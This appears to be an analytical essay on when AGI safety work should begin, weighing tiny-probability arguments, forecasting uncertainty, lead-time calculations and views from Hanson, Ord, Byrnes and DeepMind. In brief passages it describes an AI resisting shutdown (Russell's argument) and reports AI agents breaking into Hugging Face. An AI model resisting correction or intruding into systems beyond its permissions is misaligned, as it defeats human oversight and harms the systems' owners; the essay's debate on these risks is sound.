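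Whether Monton's rule excludes spending on safety depends on where the cut-off is set. In the worked example, the programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction (10% × 5% × 1%). A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would rule it out, while a cut-off of 1 in a million would not. The answer also depends on whose chance is considered. If 10,000 people work on the programme and contribute equally, each has a 1 in 200 million chance of making the difference. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, each of them should ignore the programme, although the government that employs them should fund it.

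Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any way of avoiding such gambles has a drawback. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and each one after that offers ten times as many years with a slightly smaller chance. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

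Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness**: for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger benefit that would be worth taking at that probability instead.
- **Timidity**: at some point, a very slight fall in the probability of a benefit outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
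- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, each small drop in probability can be worth accepting for a large enough gain. A long series of such trades leads from a certain benefit to a gamble with almost no chance of success. If "better than" is transitive, that gamble is better than the certain benefit, and the theory is reckless. Someone who goes by expected value can avoid this only if there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit hard to believe for many goods, and even harder for harms, because each extra year of misery does not seem to matter less than the last.

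Their result gives some support to both sides. Refusing to bet on tiny probabilities is not simply an arithmetic mistake, because the alternative is to accept recklessness or give up transitivity. But ignoring them is not simply common sense either. The paradox matters most for arguments that rely on trillions of future people, where the stakes can grow to offset any fall in probability. The worked example counts only the 8 billion people now alive, so its stakes can't grow in this way, and its last row fails the government's test.

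### Whether safety work is a tiny-probability bet

Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely act to prevent, reduce or insure against risks of about one in a million. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive is a familiar example. Lewis sees no reason to worry about Pascal's mugging at or above that probability. "Some thoughts on fanaticism" accepts that seat belts are sensible but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so someone who gives up a career for the same odds needs a further argument, which has to be based on the size of the benefit.

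Some defenders of safety work reply that the odds they have in mind are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field, when asked how likely humanity was to die out within ten years, gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and none relied on one chance in a sextillion. These figures estimate the danger, but *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) notes that a decision depends on the chance that a particular action averts the catastrophe. A stranger who promises to prevent a nuclear war in exchange for your wallet is no more believable if nuclear war is likely. By the same reasoning, a moderate risk can justify a great deal of spending if the spending works.

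A computational physicist who doubts that AI will replace scientists soon wrote that AI progress had stalled before, for as long as 30 years, and that there was no guarantee it would not stall again. The AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that there is no guarantee, but calls this "the wrong threshold". In Pascal's wager, people prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance that it will happen, but Byrnes thinks sceptics about AGI often do the reverse and fail to prepare because there is a slight chance that it won't. He compares this with leaving a heater beside the curtains because there is no guarantee that it will burn the house down.

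Byrnes doubts that anyone can justify being 95% sure that AGI is more than 30 years away, because technological forecasting is so hard. If he is right, the chance of AGI within 30 years is at least 5%. With the worked example's other figures, the programme would cost at most $50,000 per life, so the odds of AGI arriving would not be what made the gamble Pascalian.

Evidence that AGI may be achievable, including working brains and the large sums that companies are spending on building it, supports giving it a 5% chance by mid-century. The difficulty of forecasting is not enough, because teleportation is also hard to forecast and few people would give it a 5% chance by then. A sceptic who finds the evidence weak can reasonably go below 5%. But for the programme to fail the US government's test when the test counts everyone now alive, the sceptic would have to go below 0.02%, unless one of the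 other factors is also smaller, and few people who say AGI is unlikely have claimed to know enough to go that low.

### Probabilities nobody can check

Other critics object to putting numbers on the matter at all. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who writes about what he calls "Pascal's scams", gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which on simple arithmetic is worth nearly $1 million of effort. A lottery could have exactly those odds, but Szabo argues that outside lotteries, people usually arrive at a low probability because they have poor information, and then calculate with it as though it were exact. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends ignoring very low probabilities on similar grounds, based on what people can know rather than how much they should care.

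The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this worry to public policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). No past case is enough like extinction caused by AI for forecasters to estimate the risk as a car insurer would. There is also no well-tested theory of AI from which to calculate it, as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses expressed as numbers. Forecasters can't build up a record on human extinction that shows how far to trust them, as they can with elections, and success with common events may not carry over to rare ones.

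Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments owe citizens reasons they can examine, especially when a policy restricts what people may do. In their view, a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject is not such a reason. They want policies that would help across a wide range of views about the risk, including the view that it is negligible.

The worked example is as vulnerable to this as any estimate. If each of its three percentages could be ten times too high or too low, the cost per life could be anywhere from $25 to $25 million. At $25, the programme would be among the best bargains in history, but $25 million is more than the Department of Transportation would spend to save a life.

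Someone who wants to start now can answer that uncertainty doesn't justify using the low figure. If a forecaster gives equal weight to a 10% and a 0.01% chance of AGI, the overall chance is about 5%, and the programme costs about $50,000 per life. The spending would be unjustified only if the forecaster were nearly certain that the low figure is right, and unreliable evidence rarely supports near-certainty.

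This answer works against a critic who would assume the probability is zero because the estimates are unreliable, but Narayanan and Kapoor instead deny that there is a justification for giving the high estimate half the weight, or any particular weight. The averaging argument would also support paying Pascal's mugger, because if his promise gets even a little weight, a large enough promised reward makes paying him look worthwhile. The independent evidence for AGI, not the averaging, distinguishes it from the mugger's promise.

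A government still has to choose a budget, and spending nothing could also be a mistake. The disagreement matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Research into how AI systems fail would be useful even if AGI never came, so it meets Narayanan and Kapoor's test. A ban on training larger models would be very expensive if the danger were imaginary, so its supporters need much more reliable probability estimates.

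### Acting without a number

Precautionary rules are meant for decisions where no trustworthy probabilities are available. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considers it a terrible idea for most regulation. A person who followed it strictly would never cross a road. But Sunstein finds it attractive in a few circumstances. One is when the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

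Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty when removing a danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. New technologies may bring what he calls miracles, the opposite of worst cases. If regulators can't say how likely AGI is to kill everyone, they may also be unable to say how likely it is to cure cancer. A rule that considers only the worst case would make them give up a possible cure to reduce the danger even slightly. Sunstein's conditions therefore favour safety research, which gives up little, more clearly than a long halt to AI development.

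The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people should have very strong evidence before they decide there is nothing to worry about. Bengio, who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety involving 30 countries, reasons that nobody knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend and that the potential harm includes extinction. He thinks the basic case for danger is compelling, though not certain. In his view, most of the reassuring arguments he has heard fall far short of providing such strong evidence, and many are intuitions without a chain of reasoning. He accepts that AI progress could stall and AGI could take decades, but he recommends planning for faster progress as well.

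Bengio's precautionary rule requires a rough probability, but not an exact one. Ng gave the US Senate the example of radio signals from Earth attracting hostile aliens. Nobody has very strong evidence that this won't happen, yet hardly anyone wants a programme to prevent it. Bengio would have to say that AGI, unlike an alien attack, is plausible. His argument depends mostly on his reasons for thinking so, which include the steady improvement of AI across many tasks and the fact that ChatGPT reached a level he and most of his colleagues had not expected for decades. Under his rule, once a danger is plausible and grave enough, people should not wait for a precise estimate before acting.

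He also thinks risks as bad as extinction deserve special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". That is a good argument for investigating, even for someone who expects to find nothing. If $10 million of research could show that a $10 billion programme was pointless, it would save a thousand times its cost. Ng's own request for government studies of AI takeover scenarios fits this reasoning.

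### Competition with present harms

AI already causes harm through fraud, biased decisions and false information, and some critics think concern about AGI draws effort away from these problems. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calls worry about AI becoming intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He doesn't believe AI is intelligent or that present statistical techniques will make it so, and on that view nearly any time spent on the subject is wasted.

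*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a July 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a milder position. It accepts that AGI could pose extreme risks and that developers must eventually deal with them. But it considers AGI remote and the resources of researchers and policymakers limited and shrinking, so it concludes that they should devote most of their time and energy to more urgent harms. It therefore welcomes governments' decision at the 2025 Paris AI summit to move away from existential risk.

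Brookings says that research on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended, "can and should continue", because work on today's systems may give clues to the more distant danger. Someone who wants to start now could accept that and argue only about how much effort the research should get. That depends on how remote AGI is, and one of Brookings' reasons for thinking it remote has weakened. In mid-2025 it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

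Resources are limited, but that doesn't show which activities compete for them. If a government pays for AGI safety out of its budget for investigating biased algorithms, people harmed by those algorithms lose. If it funds safety research by taxing the chips used to train AI, a possibility Jones raises, the money comes mainly from AI development. Competition over skilled staff and legislative time is more plausible because they are harder to increase than money. But even those resources can sometimes serve both purposes. For example, a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would help against fraud today and against a more capable system later.

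People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would take all the public attention away from existing harms to human rights. He replies that democracies discuss many problems together, and that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also reject the either-or choice, saying that it rests on a false appearance of scarcity and that attention to building safe machines may help to solve the problems that sceptics put first. These replies show that concern for one problem need not reduce concern for another, though researchers can test whether it does in practice.

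For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers from AI.

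Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one risk, it must worry less about another. But the experiments measured only what members of the public said after reading a few headlines. A minister with one AI bill to pass, or a foundation with one grant to make, may still have to choose between addressing immediate harms and existential ones, and the experiments did not test such choices.

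## How far ahead of AGI safety work has to start

When safety work should start depends on both AGI's arrival date and the lead time, which is the number of years that adequate preparation takes. In 2019 Russell used the example of an asteroid to answer the view that safety work is worth funding but can wait. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. He expected a worldwide emergency project, because nobody can say in advance how much time a defence will take.

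An asteroid is a simpler problem than AGI. Astronomers could track it, estimate its mass and know the date of impact, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work. The chance that AGI comes soon is a reason to start safety work early, but there is also a reason to wait, because work done before the design is known may turn out not to fit.

Russell was replying to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which he considered a false analogy. The comparison relies on the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. Russell thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

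Buck Shlegeris gives a good reply to this in his talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, even though he works on AI safety himself. Suppose most designs for a Mars ship carry too little food for the journey. Nobody needs to start a research field to fix this, because the travellers don't want to starve and will pack more. Shlegeris thinks people who want early safety work must explain why AGI is different. Russell's explanation is that developers can't completely specify the fixed objectives they give AI systems, and that a highly capable system would resist being switched off because it could not then achieve its objective. If he is right, developers might discover a mistake in the objective only when they could no longer correct it.

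### When both dates are unknown

One simple rule is to start safety work when the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare. If AGI is 40 years away and preparation takes 20, work would begin in 20 years. In a 2025 forum exchange, Steven Byrnes rejected this rule because nobody knows either number, or will know until it is too late. He argued that people can already do plenty of useful work and should do it as soon as possible. He also thinks they should have done more in 1995, 2005 and 2015.

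Byrnes was replying to a forum author who put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. He suspected that the author was assuming, without argument, that preparation takes less than seven years. The author answered that the original post was only about when AGI would arrive. When to begin preparing is a separate question, and someone could argue for starting now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away.

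A forecast that AGI is far off doesn't justify waiting unless it comes with an estimate of how long preparation takes. But Byrnes also needs at least a rough estimate, because not knowing how long preparation takes isn't evidence that it takes long. The author doubted that anyone could defend a particular course of action while so little was known about what AGI would be like. Byrnes's own work is one attempt. He doesn't expect LLMs to lead to AGI, and after Yann LeCun published a plan for a different kind of AI in 2022, Byrnes wrote a critique arguing that it had an unsolved safety problem. The critique will matter only if LeCun's approach succeeds, but in that case someone will have looked at the problem years in advance.

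### What a ten-year delay costs

Uncertainty about both dates can go into one formula. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives within t years from now. If work starts after d years and the lead time is L, preparation finishes after d + L years, and people are unprepared if AGI arrives before then. Averaging over the possible lead times gives:

P(unprepared) = the sum, over each possible L, of P(L) × F(d + L)

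Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| Within | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 55% |

Suppose also that the lead time is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40 years. If work starts now, the chance of being unprepared is the average of 10%, 30% and 50%, which is 30%. If work starts in ten years, it finishes ten years later in each case, and the chance rises to the average of 30%, 40% and 55%, or about 42%.

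People who start later may work faster, because they will have better tools and know more about the problem. The last two rows of the next table allow for this.

| Plan | If the lead time today is 10 years | If it is 20 years | If it is 40 years | Overall chance of being unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Start in ten years, no faster | 30% | 40% | 55% | 42% |
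| Start in ten years, lead time a quarter shorter | 25% | 35% | 50% | 37% |
| Start in ten years, lead time halved | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Waiting therefore breaks even only if it halves the lead time. (The row for a quarter shorter assumes that the chance of AGI rises evenly between the years in the forecast.)

The forecaster's median arrival date for AGI is 40 years away and the median lead time is 20 years, so under the rule that Byrnes rejected, safety work would start in 20 years. Starting then leaves at least a 48% chance of being unprepared, because AGI may arrive earlier than the median, preparation may take longer, or both.

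Delaying the work still adds risk even if an early arrival is ruled out. Suppose the forecaster becomes certain that AGI won't arrive in the next ten years, and moves that 10% chance to the five years after. The chance of being unprepared is then 27% if work starts now and still 42% if it starts in ten years. The delay adds more risk than before, because a ten-year project that starts now is sure to finish in time. The formula supports waiting if AGI is much further off. If AGI can't arrive for 50 years and preparation never takes more than 40, a ten-year delay adds no risk.

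These percentages are invented. The example assumes that preparation is useless until it is complete, though half-finished work would probably help. It also assumes that nobody has done any of the work yet, that the work doesn't bring AGI closer, and that the lead time doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But an AGI that came soon would probably resemble today's systems, so preparing for it might take less time. The example also leaves out the cost of the work and the possibility that the lead time exceeds 40 years or that the problem has no solution.

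Being unprepared for AGI would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing one when people are unprepared and a 2% chance when they are prepared, the ten-year delay adds about 0.9 percentage points to the overall risk. If preparation reduces the risk by less than these figures assume, the delay matters less.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, with many competing firms selling systems of similar ability that improve gradually, and people mostly dealing with problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson doesn't think it's worth putting much effort into control long before anyone has seen in detail how AI systems do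 the jobs where losing control matters, because controlling past systems has usually depended on such details. In the meantime, people can invest their money and pay for more analysis later.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argues that they could have done nothing useful, and that building a research field to study nuclear war would have been absurd. In his view, people should start building a field only when the time left until they need it is roughly the time it takes to build. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. He also worries that the public will hear so many early warnings that it ignores them once the danger is real.

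People in the year 1000 had no early version of a nuclear weapon to study. AI researchers now have some of the concrete detail that Hanson asks for, from incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. It is uncertain how far the lessons from these incidents apply to AGI.

Hanson accepts that early work would make sense if AGI were likely to appear suddenly, in one place, and be too powerful for anyone to influence. If it were two centuries away on average but could arrive in any year, the yearly chance would be about 0.5%, which he told AI Impacts would be high enough to justify doing something. He thinks a sudden arrival is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small steps. For example, the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. If AI progresses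 similarly and has covered only half the distance to AGI in 70 years, it probably won't cover the rest in the next five.

Hanson's conclusion follows if this forecast is right. He gives almost no probability to AGI in the next few decades, so in the formula delay adds very little risk. But someone who agrees with him about the value of concrete detail and gives AGI a 30% chance within 20 years could justify waiting only if it greatly shortened the lead time.

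### Work that may go out of date

Early safety work could also fail because AI changes. A computer scientist who attended a workshop on AI safety illustrated this with the horses of New York. In the 1890s the city had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure and carcasses threatened public health. An engineer then might reasonably have concluded that the city needed better ways to remove the waste. But electric trolleys and cars replaced the horses, and cars brought exhaust fumes and drunk driving, which the engineer could not have foreseen.

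Safety researchers could likewise spend years on a problem that disappears. Even if the problem remains, their solution may not work on the new technology. Runaway horses and cars can both kill pedestrians, but traffic lights and airbags have little to do with controlling a horse. The computer scientist thought many basic features of machine learning would probably be obsolete within decades, including the practice of training a system first and releasing it afterwards. On this view, work on specifying rewards for today's learning systems may be useless for AGI.

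This is a good reason to give less weight to work tied to one method, but some of that work is useful before the method becomes outdated. New York needed clean streets in the 1890s regardless of what would later replace horses, and companies need to control the AI agents they use now. Some solutions also still work after the technology changes. Drivers of horse-drawn carriages kept to one side of the road, and car drivers adopted the same rule. The computer scientist agreed that the most philosophical safety research could carry over to new kinds of AI, but was less sure about technical work.

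Shlegeris suggests that researchers can look for easier versions of the problem that don't depend on how AGI is built. One example is an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick. It could run any machine-learning method, and many better algorithms, yet Shlegeris doesn't know how to use it safely to design a drug. Since real systems will be harder to work with, researchers may as well start with the easier question. An answer might partly apply to real systems, and failing to find one would be a useful warning.

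He also compares AGI with an operating system that has to stay secure for 40 years on a satellite carrying nuclear weapons. Some early decisions about how to write software make security much easier or harder to prove, so the engineers need to understand security before they begin. This is a strong argument for having the knowledge ready when design starts, but it doesn't show that research done decades earlier will be the right kind.

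Shlegeris admits he can hardly name a case of people usefully solving a technical problem 20 years in advance. His only candidate is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. An audience member pointed out that cryptographers at least had a fairly precise definition of a quantum computer, while nobody knows what AGI will look like. Shlegeris says most of the ways he expects his work to help would probably fail if AGI were more than 50 years away, and that he would rethink his plans if he learned that it was.

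### What saving the money would buy

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that money invested at a real return of a few per cent could pay for twice as much work two or three decades later. At 3% a year, a ten-year delay would increase the budget by about a third. If the larger budget shortened the lead time by a quarter, the chance of being unprepared in the worked example would still be 37%, compared with 30% for starting now. Hanson's point about money therefore isn't enough by itself to justify waiting, and much of the benefit would have to come from the extra knowledge gained in the meantime.

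Funders can also spend some of their money now and invest the rest. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The model accounts for research going out of date, growth in savings, and diminishing returns to spending. In most cases the best plan was to spend 5% to 35% of the money each year during the 2020s, while they estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. The highest rate applied when the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard to achieve. With a median of 2050 and the same difficulty, the best rate was about 5% or 6%.

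Even at 35%, the funder still has most of its money at the end of the first year, so the model doesn't support spending everything at once. It also doesn't support Hanson's advice to save nearly everything, except in special cases. Most of the model's inputs are guesses, and Cook and Corlouer say it handles other people's safety research poorly, which matters more if AGI is far away. Saving is also risky. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders they named, collapsed the following month along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.

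### Which work is best done early

Unlike money, a researcher's time can't be saved for later. Someone who spends 2026 on another subject can't make up for it by doing two years of safety work in 2040. Ord therefore asks which kinds of work benefit most from being done early.

Ord agrees with Hanson that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk was more urgent, that regulation mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the research anyway. In 2014 Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Similarly, Shlegeris reports that many safety researchers think research done in the year people build AGI will be worth five or ten times as much as research done now.

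There may be too few late years to justify waiting, even though these ratios seem to favour it. If one late year is worth ten early ones and researchers get only two late years, 20 years of early work would be worth as much as both. Doing nothing until then would also leave the field with few people ready to use the time.

Ord thinks that some work loses value if people put it off:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether current efforts are going in the wrong direction and changing them. The sooner this happens, the less effort people waste.
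- **Self-improvement** includes training people and making organisations work better, which pays off for longer if it comes early.
- **Growth** means raising money or recruiting people who will do more work later. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours.
- **Serial depth** matters when one stage of the work has to finish before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

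Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. He also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He recommended putting more early effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously. A movement that only recruited and produced no research would struggle to keep going.

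### Spreading effort over uncertain dates

Ord's advice works best if there is plenty of time. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw a reason to do more direct research early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that many people will have a chance to prepare for an AGI that arrives late, but only people working now can prepare for one that arrives soon.

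He divided the future into "soon", meaning the next 20 years, and "later", meaning the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one extra researcher is proportional to 1 divided by the total effort. An extra researcher therefore does more good on the problem that will receive less work overall. The value of extra work on the "soon" problem, divided by the value of the same work on the "later" problem, is the product of these ratios:

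- how likely AGI is to come soon rather than later;
- how relevant today's work is to a "soon" AGI compared with a "later" one;
- how much total work the "later" problem will receive compared with the "soon" one.

Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight estimates of each ratio from researchers at his institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at an early AGI was about three times as valuable, even though an early AGI was much less likely.

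That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that every 1% added to the work so far adds 1% to all future totals. This reversed the result. Work aimed at a late arrival of AGI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at an early one, because the added work has longer to grow before a late arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

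The estimates varied enough to support very different conclusions. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was thousands of times better than the other, and that people might be neglecting the possibility that AGI would arrive early. He thought embarrassment was part of the reason. If AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for that has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted the time.

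Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In 2014 he relied on a survey that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so by his current estimate much of the time he set aside for recruiting and training has passed.

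Ord now wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks people who specialise in AI risk may have focused too much on this case and neglected work that takes five years or more to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years to have its effect. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

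Ord's experience also bears on Hanson's objection to building a field early. He recalls that AI governance hardly existed when the political scientist Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years earlier, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about ten years to build, people who start now meet Hanson's test if AGI is about 12 years away, but are far too early if it is a century away. Ord and Hanson therefore disagree mainly about when AGI will come, and less about when to build a field.

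### Google DeepMind's plan for uncertain dates

AI developers have to choose safety methods without knowing how long they have to perfect them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind makes this choice. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when such AI will arrive, but think powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030.

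Some safety methods might offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Others are rougher and depend more on trial and error, but developers could use them sooner. Because time may be short, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, one that developers can put into effect quickly whenever they need it. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already build AI, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what they do and restricting who can use them. They aim to keep the formula's lead time very short for the next few generations of AI, so that the arrival date matters less.

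The plan shares one of Hanson's assumptions, that AI will not suddenly leap far ahead. Shah and colleagues expect general abilities to rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. This lets them test their methods on each generation of systems and leave much more capable ones for later. But gradual progress supports waiting only if it is also slow, and they think it may not be. If AI starts to automate AI research, computing power and research effort could themselves grow very quickly. Many small steps could then fit into a short time, leaving people little opportunity to react to new problems.

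Shah and colleagues accept that they have to prepare for dangerous AI abilities before there is clear evidence of them. They limit the guesswork by concentrating on dangers whose development they can foresee and leaving new risks from superintelligence to future research. They also focus on AI that learns by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train LLMs. If AGI comes from a very different method, developers may have to replace many of their safety measures.

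## What follows if current AI methods are a dead end

The argument for waiting starts from the claim that current methods may fail to produce AGI. The narrow version of this claim is that LLMs will stop short of AGI, however much data and computing power companies give them. The broad version is that every other method will also fail for generations.

Only the claim that AGI is far off by any method supports leaving the risk to people not yet born or not yet working. If LLMs fail but researchers find a better method in 15 years, someone who is 30 today will be 45. Dileep George, an AI researcher who takes ideas from the brain, compares LLMs to the airships of the early 1900s. Airships then performed much better than the Wright brothers' aeroplanes, but aeroplanes eventually overtook them. A sceptic in 1905 could have been right that airships were a dead end but wrong that mass air travel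 was generations away.

### Sceptics about LLMs who still expect AGI

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known critic of LLMs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. These systems learn how their surroundings work and predict what their actions would do. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said the next breakthrough would come from world models, not LLMs, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He thinks LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. In late November, the Chinese news site Sina reported that he said training on text alone will never produce human-level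 intelligence.

All of this concerns current AI methods. LeCun has started a company to pursue a different one. In 2024, Steven Byrnes wrote that LeCun's expected date for AGI looked roughly similar to that of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median Byrnes gave as 2050.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, has also argued that LLMs alone won't become AGI. In the same 2024 discussion, Byrnes said Chollet expected AGI between 2038 and 2048. Chollet later shortened his forecast to about five years, according to a forum commenter who accepted his criticisms of LLMs but found the new date extremely dubious. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast earlier again. His organisation,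 ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition is about learning, so his dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

Two founding members of OpenAI suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025 that more than scale is needed. Andrej Karpathy said AGI was still a decade away and called the remaining problems difficult but tractable. Ilya Sutskever said AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Neither statement implies that AGI is generations away.

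It is also getting harder to say which methods count as current. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, given unfamiliar games without instructions, wrote itself compact notes on the objects, the rules and its next moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this extraordinarily vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A sceptic can say that LLMs needed a new ingredient, while an enthusiast can say that the same companies kept improving the same kind of system. If the missing ingredient arrives in the next product, both are right and the dead end has caused no delay. LeCun's claim about text has the same limitation, because developers already train leading models on images and other data too.

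Some people think current methods have already produced AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI had arrived, or probably had, but neither gave a definition or a test.

### Aliens and meteors

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet about why LLMs did so badly on the first ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet said ordinary people hired online scored 85%. The best AI entry on the hidden test scored 34%.

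Chollet explained the gap by separating skill from intelligence, which he defined as the ability to master a new skill from very little data. In his view, an LLM mostly interpolates between examples in its training data, and it stops learning after training because its weights are fixed. He thought a larger model would have more skills without being more intelligent. He accepted that such a model might automate many jobs, but thought AGI would require combining neural networks with a search through possible programs. Astra's results have since made the evidence from the puzzles out of date. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 99.9% on a later, harder ARC test when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only its written notes. But the argument that followed the interview doesn't depend on the scores, because it was about what to do if Chollet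 was right.

In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS (2024) agreed with Chollet and wrote that, if he was right, this was "strong evidence that work on AI Safety is not overwhelmingly valuable". Researchers would know very little about what AGI would look like, so they would have little hope of steering it. JWS thought only people who believed scaling would suffice could narrow the uncertainty enough to compare AI safety with other causes. One influential forecasting model, for example, assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving and scaling up present methods.

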